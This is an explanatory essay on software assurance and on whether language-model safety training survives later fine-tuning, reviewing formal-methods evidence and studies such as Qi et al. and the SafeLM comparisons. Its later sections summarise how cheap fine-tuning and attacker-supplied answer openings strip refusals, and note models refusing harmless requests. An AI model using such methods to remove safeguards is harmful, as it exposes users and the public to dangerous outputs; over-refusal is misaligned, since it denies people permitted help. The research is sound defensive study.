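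In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious approach, which looks for a theory that is still plausible but predicts a high risk. In this example, if the remote theory counts as plausible, the estimate is 60% and the guardrail blocks the action; otherwise the estimate is 2% and the action goes ahead. The team derived mathematical limits on the risk for this kind of rule, but the limits assume that the correct theory is among those the system considers. A real system would also have to approximate the calculation with a trained network, so part of the original problem returns. Bengio responds that more computing power should bring such a network closer to the right probabilities, whereas it may help a goal-seeking system find new ways to cheat.

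### Who writes the specification?

Critics doubt that anyone can define harm mathematically. In the phishing example, the same email is harmless from one sender and criminal from another, so no formula based on the text alone can separate the two cases.

Defenders reply that a useful specification can be much narrower than "do no harm". The Tokeneer team listed only the few properties that made the system secure. Engineers have exact limits for voltages and drug doses. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly distinguish alignment, which depends on context, from hard limits that should hold in every context, such as a ban on detailed guidance for making human pathogens more lethal. That ban is easier to state than human values are, but it is still in English, and "detailed guidance" would be difficult to define mathematically.

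AI could help draft the formal rules. CaMeLoT already uses a language model to turn parts of a user's request into such rules, and ordinary code then rejects any rule that is badly formed or mentions a tool that doesn't exist. But a rule can pass that check and still not mean what the user wanted, so a person has to read it, as the NSA's reviewers learned to read Z.

### Does the world model match the world?

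A proof about the electricity network holds only if the equations describing the network are right. The total chance of harm is at most the chance of harm when the equations are right, plus the chance that they are wrong. If the proof limits the chance of harm under the equations to one in a million, but engineers think there is a 1% chance that the equations leave out something important, the overall limit is slightly above 1%, and a better proof would barely lower it.

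One reply is to make the model deliberately pessimistic, so that it allows for more than can happen. CaMeLoT does this with loops, and engineers do it when they assume the hottest day on record. The verifier then rejects some plans that would have been safe. Anthropic made the same tradeoff when it blocked nearly all biology questions. Another reply is to keep comparing the model with measurements and switch to a simple backup controller as soon as they differ. This works if the difference appears before any damage and a safe backup exists.

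Both replies are much more convincing for a power grid than for a general assistant. Nobody has equations that predict what a reader will do with an answer about chemistry or a message from a stranger, and no backup controller can retract an answer once the assistant has given it.

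## What the software figures prove, and when retrofitting has worked

Praxis's low defect counts are central to the case for building assurance in, but almost all the evidence for them comes from Praxis itself, which wrote the software, counted the defects and published the results. The sample is only five projects, and nobody built a second version of any of them by ordinary methods for comparison. Hall's chart of the evidence for low defect rates compares one Praxis project, which had 0.04 defects per thousand lines, to industry averages from another source. The gap may come from the method, but it may also come from unusually good engineers or from customers who knew exactly what they wanted.

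Praxis judged defects against the formal specification, so if the specification left out something a customer wanted, the omission would not necessarily count as a defect. The number of known faults also depends on how heavily people use a program. Warranties gave customers a reason to report faults, but Chapman doesn't say how long the warranties lasted or how much use each figure reflects.

### An outside study of the air traffic system

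Outside researchers checked one project, the London air traffic system CDIS. Praxis gave them access to its records, including about 3,000 fault reports from before delivery. Pfleeger and Hatton (1997) published the analysis in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, and Finney (1998) goes through the results in a thesis.

Praxis had specified all of CDIS formally but used formal methods to design only part of it, so the researchers could compare code from formal and informal designs within one project.

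| | Formal design | Informal design |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 102,000 | about 78,000 |
| Changes per kloc due to faults, before delivery | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Faults per module in unit testing | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Changes per kloc after delivery, to June 1994 | 0.58 | 1.61 |

Before delivery, the formally and informally designed code needed about the same number of changes. After delivery, the informally designed code needed nearly three times as many as the formally designed code. Formal design may not explain the difference, because Praxis had used it mainly for the critical modules and had given those to its best developers. The informally designed code also included the user interface, where people notice faults quickly. Pfleeger and Hatton concluded that they had no quantitative evidence that formal design alone produces better code.

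The researchers did find some evidence for formal specification. The code was unusually simple, with loosely connected modules, and this was as true of the informally designed parts as of the rest. They thought the simplicity probably came from the specification that all the parts shared, and that simpler code made the system easier to test. Praxis also tested very thoroughly, because its contract required a test for every statement in the code. About two thirds of the faults that the Praxis team found before delivery turned up only in system and acceptance testing. That is a lot of late discoveries for a method that aims to prevent defects or catch them at once, though CDIS was the only project in Chapman's table without strong static verification.

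The study also shows how much a defect density depends on what is counted. Chapman's figure of 0.75 per kloc for CDIS works out at about 148 defects. The researchers counted 185 changes to delivered code, and the records contain 273 reported problems, or about 1.4 per kloc. Each is a reasonable count of something slightly different. A comparison between two companies could easily be off by a factor of two just because they counted differently.

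### Later faults in Tokeneer

The Praxis table lists no defects after delivery for Tokeneer, the NSA's access-control experiment. When the NSA released the code in 2008, Route Fifty's *NSA posts secrets to writing secure code* (2008) described it as a demonstration of how to develop code "with zero defects" at reasonable cost. The release also let anyone check the code for defects.

In *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis describes opening one of the largest files and finding, within an hour, what he took to be a logic error. The program kept a flag that should have shown whether anything had gone wrong with the audit log. Most of the code that changed this flag turned it on after a failure and otherwise left it alone. But the code for deleting a log file combined the flag's old value with the new result using "and", where one would expect "or". A successful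 deletion therefore cleared the record of an earlier failure, and a failed deletion left no record unless something else had already failed.

He also disliked the style. The programmers had typed out 17 nearly identical file names, one per line, which a line or two of code could have generated. Extra lines like these raise productivity measured in lines per day and lower the defect rate measured per line.

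By 2011, outside readers and newer tools had found five defects in Tokeneer's core. *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* (Barnes, 2011) describes two as harmless in the code as it stood and three as potential insecurities. The latest tools, on their strictest setting, would have caught one of the three. Proving the remaining security properties, which the project had not had time to do, would have caught another, and a closer check of which code the tests had exercised could have caught the third. Five defects in about 10,000 lines is 0.5 per thousand lines, which is worse than the published figure for SHOLIS. But Tokeneer has had far more scrutiny, and nobody knows what the same scrutiny would find in the other four projects.

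Engineers disagree about how much to conclude from Tokeneer's low bug count. On a mailing list for safety specialists, Derek Jones suggested that few bugs were known because very few people had used the system for real work. He pointed to a 2010 review that had found 20 new problems, half of which could lead to a system failure. Thomas (2017), in *Bursting the formal methods bubble*, replied that the NSA never intended to put Tokeneer into operation, and that it may be the most analysed code ever. Both points are fair, but expert reading and years of daily use tend to expose different faults. The security requirements also assumed that everyone near the secure room had passed a strict clearance, so the system had to prevent accidental access but not a deliberate attack.

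The review that Jones cited contains some of the better evidence for the method. Barnes reports that the most significant errors it found were in the support software, about 3,700 lines that connect the core to card readers and other devices. The same engineers wrote both parts, but they wrote the support software in ordinary Ada without a formal specification. The support software is the closest thing in the Praxis data to a control group, though an imperfect one, since code that deals with devices may be harder to get right.

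Other verified software has had faults in similar places. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems with proofs of correctness and found 16 bugs. Most of the false assumptions behind the bugs concerned the boundary between verified and unverified code. For example, a proof might depend on a file or network connection behaving in a way that the real one does not.

### Comparisons with a second team

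One of the best-known claims from outside Praxis comes from IBM, which used the notation Z for 37,000 lines of a new release of CICS, its transaction-processing system. IBM estimated that this cut development costs by 9%. Finney could not establish how IBM reached this figure. The company seems to have multiplied the number of problems avoided by a standard cost per problem, and it may have left out the time spent writing the specifications. IBM also reported about 2.5 times fewer customer problems in the Z code, but only for the first eight months, and much of the other code was probably old and heavily used.

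A proper comparison needs two teams with the same task. British Aerospace ran one in the 1990s for a small gateway that sorts messages by security classification. The two teams worked independently, starting from the same requirements, and one added formal specification to the usual process. That team's analyst asked the customer about 60 questions, while the other team's analyst asked about 40. The extra questions were mostly about data and unusual cases, and they exposed an exception that the requirements had missed.

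The other team missed it too, until its finished program failed the first team's tests. The repair raised a standard measure of the program's complexity from 10 to 74. Apart from training, the formal work added no cost or time. Praxis would have predicted almost exactly this result, but it comes from one small program, and the engineers who designed the two versions had different amounts of experience.

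Green and Westfold describe a blind trial that the NSA arranged. Two teams received the same requirements, money and time, and neither knew about the other. The University of Maryland tested both systems, and a second company checked its results. On critical errors, the most serious measure, the formal team's system scored 75% and the conventional team's 56%. The account comes from Kestrel, which developed the formal team's tool but did not know about the trial at the time. Even the better score is far below the reliability that an aircraft needs.

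Together, these comparisons suggest that an exact specification helps, mainly because it forces people to ask questions early. They don't establish how much it helps, and they certainly don't show that any team could expect a hundredfold improvement from adopting the method.

### Whether late repairs cost more

The other half of the Praxis argument is about money. Many engineers believe that a mistake in the requirements costs up to a hundred times more to fix at the end of a project than at the beginning. The reasoning is plausible, since a late correction also affects everything the team has built on the mistake.

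In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the data behind this belief. The earliest report dates from 1976. In 1981, Barry Boehm's book *Software Engineering Economics* combined results from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs into a curve that rose about a hundredfold on large projects and much less on small ones. Nearly every later citation leads back to that book and Boehm's related work, and the original data are not public. One NASA paper lists nine sources for the effect, but Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's book used real project data. Four of the others were made-up examples.

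They then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, medical devices and design tools. The developers timed their work as they did it and logged the stage where each defect arose and the stage where they removed it. The table gives the median minutes spent per defect, including finding it and checking the repair.

| Where the defect arose | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
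|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

The largest increase here was about two and a half times, and even that was not statistically significant. The only clear rise in the whole dataset was for planning mistakes, which took three times as long to fix when developers found them in unit testing as when they found them immediately. Menzies and colleagues think better languages and tools have made old code much easier to change.

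The result is strong evidence against a universal law, but it has limits that matter for critical software. Most projects were small, with a median team of six people, and Boehm's curve was fairly flat for small projects. All the teams followed the Team Software Process, in which developers check their own work against a list before colleagues inspect it. They removed 44% of their defects before coding began, and these may have included the ones that would have been expensive to fix later. Two of the four authors work for the institute that developed this process. The data also stop at delivery, so they exclude the cost of repairing software in an aircraft already in service.

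Later figures from one of the same authors suggest that this last limit matters. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) gives average repair times for three organisations. At an avionics developer, a defect took about 8 minutes to fix if colleagues found it in code inspection and nearly four hours if it was not found until system testing. At a business software company, the time was 9 minutes in system testing but more than four hours after release. At the third organisation, the time rose much less, from about 10 minutes in code inspection to about half an hour after release.

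These averages don't compare the same kind of defect at each stage, and the defects that survive longest may be the hardest. Still, a thirtyfold difference in avionics is close to the old rule. Praxis worked in an industry where the rule is most likely to hold, and the rule's advocates have a weaker case when they apply it to software in general.

Lines per day are also an imperfect guide to what a customer pays, because Praxis charged up to 50% more than the standard daily rate. A customer could still save money overall if the software needed fewer repairs, but the published productivity figures can't show whether it did.

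### The price of proving a whole program

The Praxis teams proved selected properties. The best-known attempt to prove everything about a substantial program is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C do what a formal specification requires.

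The proof took about 20 person-years. Around nine of these went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse, and 11 went into proving seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took about two more. The team produced about three lines of verified code per person-day, excluding the reusable work and assuming 220 working days a year, compared with seven on SHOLIS and 38 on Tokeneer. The developers later estimated the cost at roughly $400 per line, compared with about $1,000 for conventional software built to a high security standard, which comes with much weaker evidence.

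At that price, a full proof is affordable for a kernel and hardly anything larger. Proving a million lines would cost $400 million at the same rate per line, and the rate would probably rise because larger programs have more parts that can affect one another.

Better tools have been reducing the work involved for some time. In 2018 AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, returned to Tokeneer, as described in *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018). A version translated into the newer SPARK language had 234 checks that the tools could not prove. After changes to the code and its contracts, 39 remained, and the engineers justified those by hand. They then planted four security flaws, including a back door and an information leak, and the tools found all four. This project retrofitted stronger proof onto 15-year-old code, but that code had been in SPARK from the start.

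Language models can now also write proofs of this kind, which a separate program can check. This should reduce the largest item in seL4's budget, writing the proofs. They help less with the specification, because people still have to confirm that it describes what they want. For an old program with no exact specification, writing one could become most of the work.

### The Chinook engine software

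Engineers who distrust retrofitting often cite the Chinook HC2, an upgraded transport helicopter that the Royal Air Force received in the early 1990s. A new computer, known as FADEC, controlled fuel flow to the helicopter's engines. The Ministry of Defence's test centre at Boscombe Down had a contractor examine the finished software with static analysis.

The contractor stopped after analysing less than a fifth of the code because there seemed little point in continuing. It had already recorded almost 500 anomalies, dozens of them in the most serious category. Boscombe Down wanted the software rewritten. The ministry thought this kind of analysis did not suit the way the code was written, and the helicopter went into service anyway. In June 1994 a Chinook HC2 crashed on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. No inquiry has established that the engine software was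 to blame.

The review found enough anomalies to make the analysts distrust the software, but it gave them no practical way to settle whether the helicopter was safe. An anomaly may be anything from a mismatch with the documents to a fault that stops an engine, and nobody could sort the anomalies quickly enough to tell which were dangerous.

Analysing software after it has been written can reach a conclusion if someone pays for the work. Finney describes two cases from nuclear power. Checking the existing code for the Sizewell B power station in England took about 200 person-years, ten times the proof effort for seL4. At the Darlington station in Canada, a team of 60 spent a year inspecting software that had already been tested for many years. The inspection mainly produced confidence, and the organisations involved were satisfied enough to keep using formal methods. A nuclear operator may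 think that worth the money, but few other customers could afford it.

Mondex, an electronic-cash card from the 1990s, had a milder version of this problem. The team proving its security worked from an existing design and saw that a very small change would have made the proof much easier, but the programmers were too far along to make it. The team finished the proof anyway, in 200 handwritten pages, and found a security flaw that the developers corrected.

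### Tools that look for particular faults

Less ambitious forms of late analysis have done better. Nichols studied 35 projects in which teams ran commercial or free analysis tools on code in ordinary languages such as C, C++ and Java. These tools search for patterns that usually indicate a mistake, such as memory that a program never releases, whereas SPARK's Examiner is meant to show that a program is correct.

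At the organisation that made design software, the tool ran automatically after programmers submitted their code. It caught 38% of the remaining defects, which Nichols estimates lowered the number left after testing from 1.9 to 1.2 per thousand lines of code. In the avionics projects, the tool caught 14%, while inspection by colleagues caught 68% of what was left. Repairs were quick because the warnings pointed to specific lines. The tools reduced defects and saved more effort in later testing than they took to use.

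The saving is an estimate. Nichols had no comparable projects without the tools, so he modelled how many defects would have been missed and how long they would have taken to repair later. He left out the cost of licences and training, and all three organisations already had disciplined development processes. Even so, the result counts against the strong form of "you can't polish dirt". Teams can save time by applying a tool to ordinary code if they want fewer defects and don't need proof that there are none.

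Chapman himself acknowledges another success, Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier. It analyses finished device drivers, the programs that let Windows work with printers, graphics cards and other hardware. It uses theorem proving and model checking to compare each driver with Microsoft's rules for writing one. A typical rule is that a driver must release a lock before trying to take it again. The tool can miss faults and raise false alarms, yet Chapman calls it "very very useful".

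It avoids the two problems that defeated the Chinook review. Microsoft wrote the rules once, for thousands of drivers, so nobody has to reconstruct the purpose of each program. The rules concern how a driver interacts with Windows, so the tool can ignore most of what happens inside the driver, but it also doesn't check whether, for example, a printer driver prints the right page.

### The Little Bird helicopter

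The strongest retrofit in this field depends even less on the old software's internal workings. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used it in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, a programme to make vehicles resistant to hacking. A separate team ran penetration tests on both the original vehicles and the secured ones, and the Air Force Research Laboratory published the team's report (2017).

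The helicopter's mission computer ran Linux, which has millions of lines of code and no prospect of being proved correct. Engineers moved the computer's software onto seL4 in stages. They first put the existing system into a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, running on seL4. This step alone improved security very little, because an attacker who took over Linux still controlled everything inside the virtual machine. The engineers then divided the software so that less trustworthy parts, such as the camera program, ran separately from the rest. Finally, they turned critical functions into small programs that ran directly on seL4, and specified which parts could communicate with which.

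At the start of the programme, hackers could have taken control of the helicopter fairly easily. In 2015 the attack team had six weeks with the modified system. They started inside one part of its computer, where a real attacker would first have had to gain access, but they could not break out of that part. In February 2017 the helicopter flew over Arizona while hostile camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

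Nobody had to find the bugs in the camera software or in Linux, because the kernel's proof covers whatever the confined program does, even under an attacker's control. Engineers did have to understand the old system well enough to divide it and decide which connections the mission needed, since a careless connection could have let an attacker through without any fault in seL4.

Some of the assurance was also built in from the start. seL4's designers developed the kernel with proof in mind, and spent years on its 8,700 lines so that flaws in the millions of lines running on it would matter less. Little Bird therefore supports both sides to some extent. Old software became much safer without a rewrite, but only because it ran on this new kernel.

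Confinement has worked better in these cases than proving things about the inside of an old component, but it only limits what the component can reach. Confining the camera program doesn't make its pictures accurate, which is acceptable because the helicopter can fly without a camera. Confinement would have helped much less with the Chinook's engine software, because its job was to control the fuel, and a fault could do harm through that one connection, which engineers couldn't remove. The most they could add from outside is a simple independent limit, such as a device that cuts the fuel when an engine turns too fast, but this can't restart an engine that the software has wrongly shut down.

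## Does added safety survive later training?

The proof of seL4 holds as long as nobody changes the kernel, but language models often change after their safety training. A company may fine-tune a model on its customer emails, a hobbyist may download one and adapt it, or the developer may train it further for mathematics. Each time, training adjusts the same weights that produce the safe behaviour. Maini and colleagues want safety to start in pretraining largely because they expect safety added afterwards to wear off during later training, which experiments can test.

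### Early warnings

In 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Meta released the weights of Llama 2. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested both models with 330 harmful requests based on the companies' lists of prohibited uses. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and raised the share of requests that got a fully harmful answer from 1.8% to 88.8%.

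Fine-tuning on harmless data also made the models less safe. After training on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of harmful requests they fulfilled rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 model. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data only lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 19.7%, and 1,000 examples did no better. The researchers worried about customers who would never notice the change, such as a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor high school students and assumes it is still as safe as the original.

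Later models of similar size don't keep their safety training any better. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion weights on just 100 harmless examples. The attack success rate rose from 6% to 75% for Llama and from 7% to 64% for Qwen. Adding safety training on about 10,000 refusals beforehand brought both rates to zero, but the same fine-tuning then raised them to about 60% and 68%.

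How much safety a model loses depends heavily on how someone fine-tunes it. When Guo and colleagues adjusted all the weights, Llama's score on a broad test of knowledge also fell, from 69% to 55%, a drop few customers would accept. With LoRA, a very common method that needs less computing power and restricts how the weights can change, 100 examples did not make the standard models less safe. But they raised the attack success rate from zero to 11% in the Llama model with about 10,000 extra refusals, and to 24.5% in one with only 256. After 5,000 examples, the rate reached 45% for the standard Llama model and 9% for the standard Qwen model. Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models behave the same way.

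### Refusals that are a few words deep

The best-known explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

After safety training, Llama 2 opened its answers to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. Forcing the base model, which had no safety training, to start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful answers from 69% to 2%. The base model had already learned in pretraining that an answer seldom goes on to help after opening with a refusal, so safety training can produce good test scores by teaching little more than the opening.

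The arithmetic shows why this is fragile. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening)

Suppose a base model starts to comply with 80% of harmful requests and continues harmfully in 90% of those cases, for an overall harmful response rate of 72%. If safety training cuts the first number to 0.1% but leaves the second unchanged, the overall rate falls to 0.09% and the model looks very safe in tests. But if anything gets it past the opening of its response, it still continues harmfully 90% of the time.

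Qi and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the predictions of safety-trained models and their base models, token by token, on harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens but were similar after that. Ordinary safety training does little to change the later predictions. The example answers used in training don't begin explaining a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the rest of a harmful answer, so it is never penalised for it. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the predictions for the opening tokens most, which helps to explain why so little fine-tuning was enough.

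In one of two remedies they tried, the researchers fine-tuned the finished Llama 2 model on 256 "safety recovery examples", in which an answer starts harmfully, breaks off and turns into a refusal. The attack success rate then fell from 42% to 3% when an attacker supplied the first five tokens of an answer, and from 57% to 4.5% with 40 tokens. The model's score for general helpfulness fell only slightly. Later fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened its safety less than before, though fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it unsafe.

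Shallowness therefore comes from the usual training examples, and later training can correct at least some of it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this with a different method, preference training in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe words about three times as strongly as the standard version over the whole answer, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens.

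The other remedy protects the opening of the model's response during fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues changed the training objective to keep the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to where they started. Ordinary fine-tuning to summarise conversations raised Llama 2's attack success rate from 1.5% to 23%. With the constraint, the rate rose to 3%, and the summaries were almost as good. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the rate was 5% with the constraint and 89% without it. But the constraint only works if whoever fine-tunes the model agrees to use it.

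### What fine-tuning leaves intact

Guo and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. When a model had been fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, training it on ten safety examples was enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero. After 5,000 harmless examples, it took 50 safety examples. Without any retraining, making answers begin with an apology cut the rate from 60% to 2% in the Llama model with the most safety training.

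They also read off which words that model was leaning towards at each layer. The signal for refusing still grew as the request passed through the network, but the signal for complying now grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one recovered 97% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because copying the state of the last layer before the output comes close to copying the answer.

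The quick recovery helps only people who check a model after fine-tuning it, since they can repair it with almost no effort. It also doesn't explain why harmless data weakens safety. One proposed cause is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a response. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several others, including that safety depends on a small share of the weights and that some harmless data resembles the safety data too closely. These explanations could all be true.

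### Elasticity

One proposed cause, the sheer amount of pretraining, would be much harder to fix. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that when later training disturbs a model, it drifts back towards the data it saw most of. They call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring, representing the smaller dataset, stretches further under the same pull.

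In their theory, the size of a dataset corresponds to the stiffness of a spring. If a model has learned from pretraining data and safety data, and someone then adds a little of something else, its fit to both gets worse in roughly this proportion:

size of pretraining data × loss of fit to it ≈ size of safety data × loss of fit to it

If a model were pretrained on a thousand times as much text as its safety training used, later training would erode its fit to the safety text about a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. If this is right, choosing better safety examples can't fully solve the problem. The obvious remedy is to include safety in pretraining, so that later training erodes it more slowly.

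To test the idea, Ji and colleagues trained small models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safe training began with the best scores, but their scores fell fastest and ended up below the others. The fall then slowed, as it would if the models were nearing their behavior from before the safety training. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models, across three sizes up to 7 billion weights, and in versions of one model with more pretraining.

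In a second experiment, the team saved copies of a model at several points during fine-tuning. They trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and vice versa. Moving a later copy back towards an earlier one was easier in all 27 comparisons, though in one the difference was only about 0.1%.

The theory makes strong simplifications. It assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and treats the model as if it had learned from all the datasets at once, ignoring their order. The safety experiments used unsafe conversations to move the models back towards their pretraining behaviour, which isn't the same as fine-tuning on harmless data. Ji and colleagues also say they lacked the resources to follow a model through the whole of pretraining and alignment. Tice's models are a counterexample, since further training on harmless material did not move them back towards their pretraining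 behaviour.

### SafeLM and its twin

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) made the most direct comparison, between SafeLM, Maini's safety-pretrained model, and SmolLM2, an ordinary model with the same architecture and 1.7 billion weights. Both received the same safety post-training and then the same fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. The researchers measured the average attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests.

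After the mathematics training, the share of harmful requests that SafeLM complied with rose from 0.16% to 0.80%, while SmolLM2's rose from 2.58% to 14.16%. A developer might have considered both models safe before that training.

SafeLM is a much weaker model than SmolLM2, averaging 27% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 48% for SmolLM2. On two of the tests, both multiple-choice, SafeLM did little better than guessing. In Maini's own comparison the safety text barely reduced ability, so the gap here probably has other causes, such as differences in the rest of the pretraining. A weak model may also fail to produce a harmful answer because it can't write a useful one. The comparison is good evidence that safety pretraining lasts better under harmless fine-tuning, and it agrees with Maini's results, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the safety text.

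### Passing durable safety to another model

Shang and colleagues then asked whether an ordinary model could gain SafeLM's durability without repeating pretraining. They used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own text and a teacher model corrects it word by word.

The student is SmolLM2, and the teacher is the SafeLM base model. The student begins to answer a prompt from SafeLM's safety text, and at each token both models assign probabilities to the possible next tokens. For example, halfway through a sentence explaining a fraud, the student might give a 60% probability to a word that continues the explanation, while the teacher gives that word 5% and gives a higher probability to a word that turns the sentence into a warning. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the gap between them (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), added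 up over the whole answer. This counts for 70% of the training signal, and ordinary instruction examples make up the other 30% so that the student keeps its general abilities.

The table compares students that had ordinary safety post-training with students that learned from SafeLM. The figures are average attack success rates before and after the mathematics training.

| Student | Safety training | Before | After | Rise in points |
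|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion weights | Ordinary | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 |
| | From SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Ordinary | 0.55% | 18.74% | 18.19 |
| | From SafeLM | 1.70% | 11.57% | 9.87 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Ordinary | 0.47% | 16.66% | 16.19 |
| | From SafeLM | 0.44% | 11.86% | 11.42 |

SmolLM2, the student, kept its general abilities, averaging 48.20% on the general tests, while SafeLM, the teacher, averaged 27.42%. A student can therefore learn a teacher's safety without taking on its weaker general abilities. These tests don't measure whether SmolLM2 also learned to refuse harmless requests, though much of SafeLM's excessive refusal came from post-training, and the version used as the teacher had not been post-trained.

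The method needed both SafeLM as the teacher and corrections to the student's own answers. When the student learned from answers SafeLM had written instead, its rate after the mathematics training was 15.5%, slightly worse than with ordinary safety training. A likely reason is that SafeLM's answers seldom start badly, so the student never learned to recover from a bad start. Recovery examples also teach this skill. When the teacher was a model with ordinary safety training, correcting the student's own answers didn't help either, and the rate was 15.8%.

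This result weakens the strongest argument for building safety into every model. SmolLM2 and the two Llama models had already finished pretraining on ordinary text, yet their added safety still became more durable. A developer could in principle transfer safety from a small model to a large one, at a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining the large one again. However, the durability here came from a model that had safety in its pretraining. Similarly, the Little Bird helicopter's old software became safer because it ran on a kernel that had taken years to prove correct.

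It is uncertain how far the method extends. It closed about 60% of the gap in durability between ordinary safety training and SafeLM for SmolLM2, about 47% for the 3-billion-weight Llama, and about 31% for the 8-billion-weight one. The decline may be due to model size, in which case the method might work even less well on models hundreds of times larger. Or it may be because the Llama models split text into different tokens from SafeLM, which makes the word-by-word comparison less exact. SafeLM is also the only teacher that Shang and colleagues could test, because few models with safety pretraining are publicly available.

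### The last text before post-training

A simpler way to get some durability might be to choose the text a model trains on last. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (July 2026) made six copies of a model with 1 billion weights, partway through pretraining at 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of a single kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics or safety material. The safety material consisted of harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers, with critiques or revisions.

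All six copies then went through the same post-training. They were first trained on example conversations, some with refusals, and were hard to tell apart afterward. The copy trained on safety text refused 88% of harmful requests, and the copy trained on web text refused 90%. After preference training for general helpfulness, the web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text copy's by 24.0.

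The same thing happened when the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the two copies to find greatest common divisors. The copies learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 17 points in the web-text copy and by 6 in the safety-text copy. Neither kind of training had anything to do with safety, and testing the copies beforehand would not have shown which one would lose more.

The timing of the safety text mattered a great deal. Two more copies trained on the same safety text and web text, but in opposite orders. The refusal rate fell by an average of 21 points across three sets of requests when the safety text came last, and by 36 when it came first. Ji's theory can't explain this difference because it depends only on how much data a model has seen. The result fits better with Tice's finding that a short stage of aligned examples at the very end worked almost as well as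 including them throughout.

The amount of safety text relative to earlier training also mattered. The researchers repeated the experiment with the same 500 million tokens on versions of the model already trained on more text. The advantage of safety text shrank from 9 points at 49 billion tokens to 3 at 504 billion (less than the uncertainty in that measurement) and about half a point at 4 trillion. The final text seems to need to be between 0.1% and 1% of what came before it. If that proportion holds for larger models, one already trained on 4 trillion tokens would need 4 to 40 billion tokens of safety text. That would fit within Olmo 3's midtraining, but nobody has tried it yet.

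The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse, which is only partly the same as safety. The copy trained on it also refused more harmless requests and scored about one point lower on general tests. When the researchers used a classifier to judge whether the answers were actually harmful, they found at most a weak difference between the two copies.

### Who needs durable safety

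Durability matters least for a model that people use only through a developer's website or app, because users can't change the weights. Further training by the developer may erode the added safety, as in Lu's experiment, but this happens before release, when the developer can still test and repair the model.

Customer fine-tuning is riskier. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) argues that a closed model with a fine-tuning service has a risk profile closer to that of an open model, because removing the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 took similar cost and effort. Keeping the weights secret is therefore not enough. But a company that runs such a service can take precautions that would be impossible if it published the weights. It can screen the training data, although this means reading customers' files, and Qi and colleagues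 showed in 2023 that harmless-looking data can pass the screening and still weaken a model's safeguards. It can also add safety examples, protect the opening words of the model's answers from change, and test every fine-tuned model before the customer gets it.

This control made a large difference for Safety Reflection Pretraining, a method that has a model label its own text as safe or unsafe. *Beyond Safe Data* reports an attack success rate of 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after hostile fine-tuning when the company mixed in a few of its own examples and controlled how the model generated its answers. Without those two measures, the rates were 21% and 80%.

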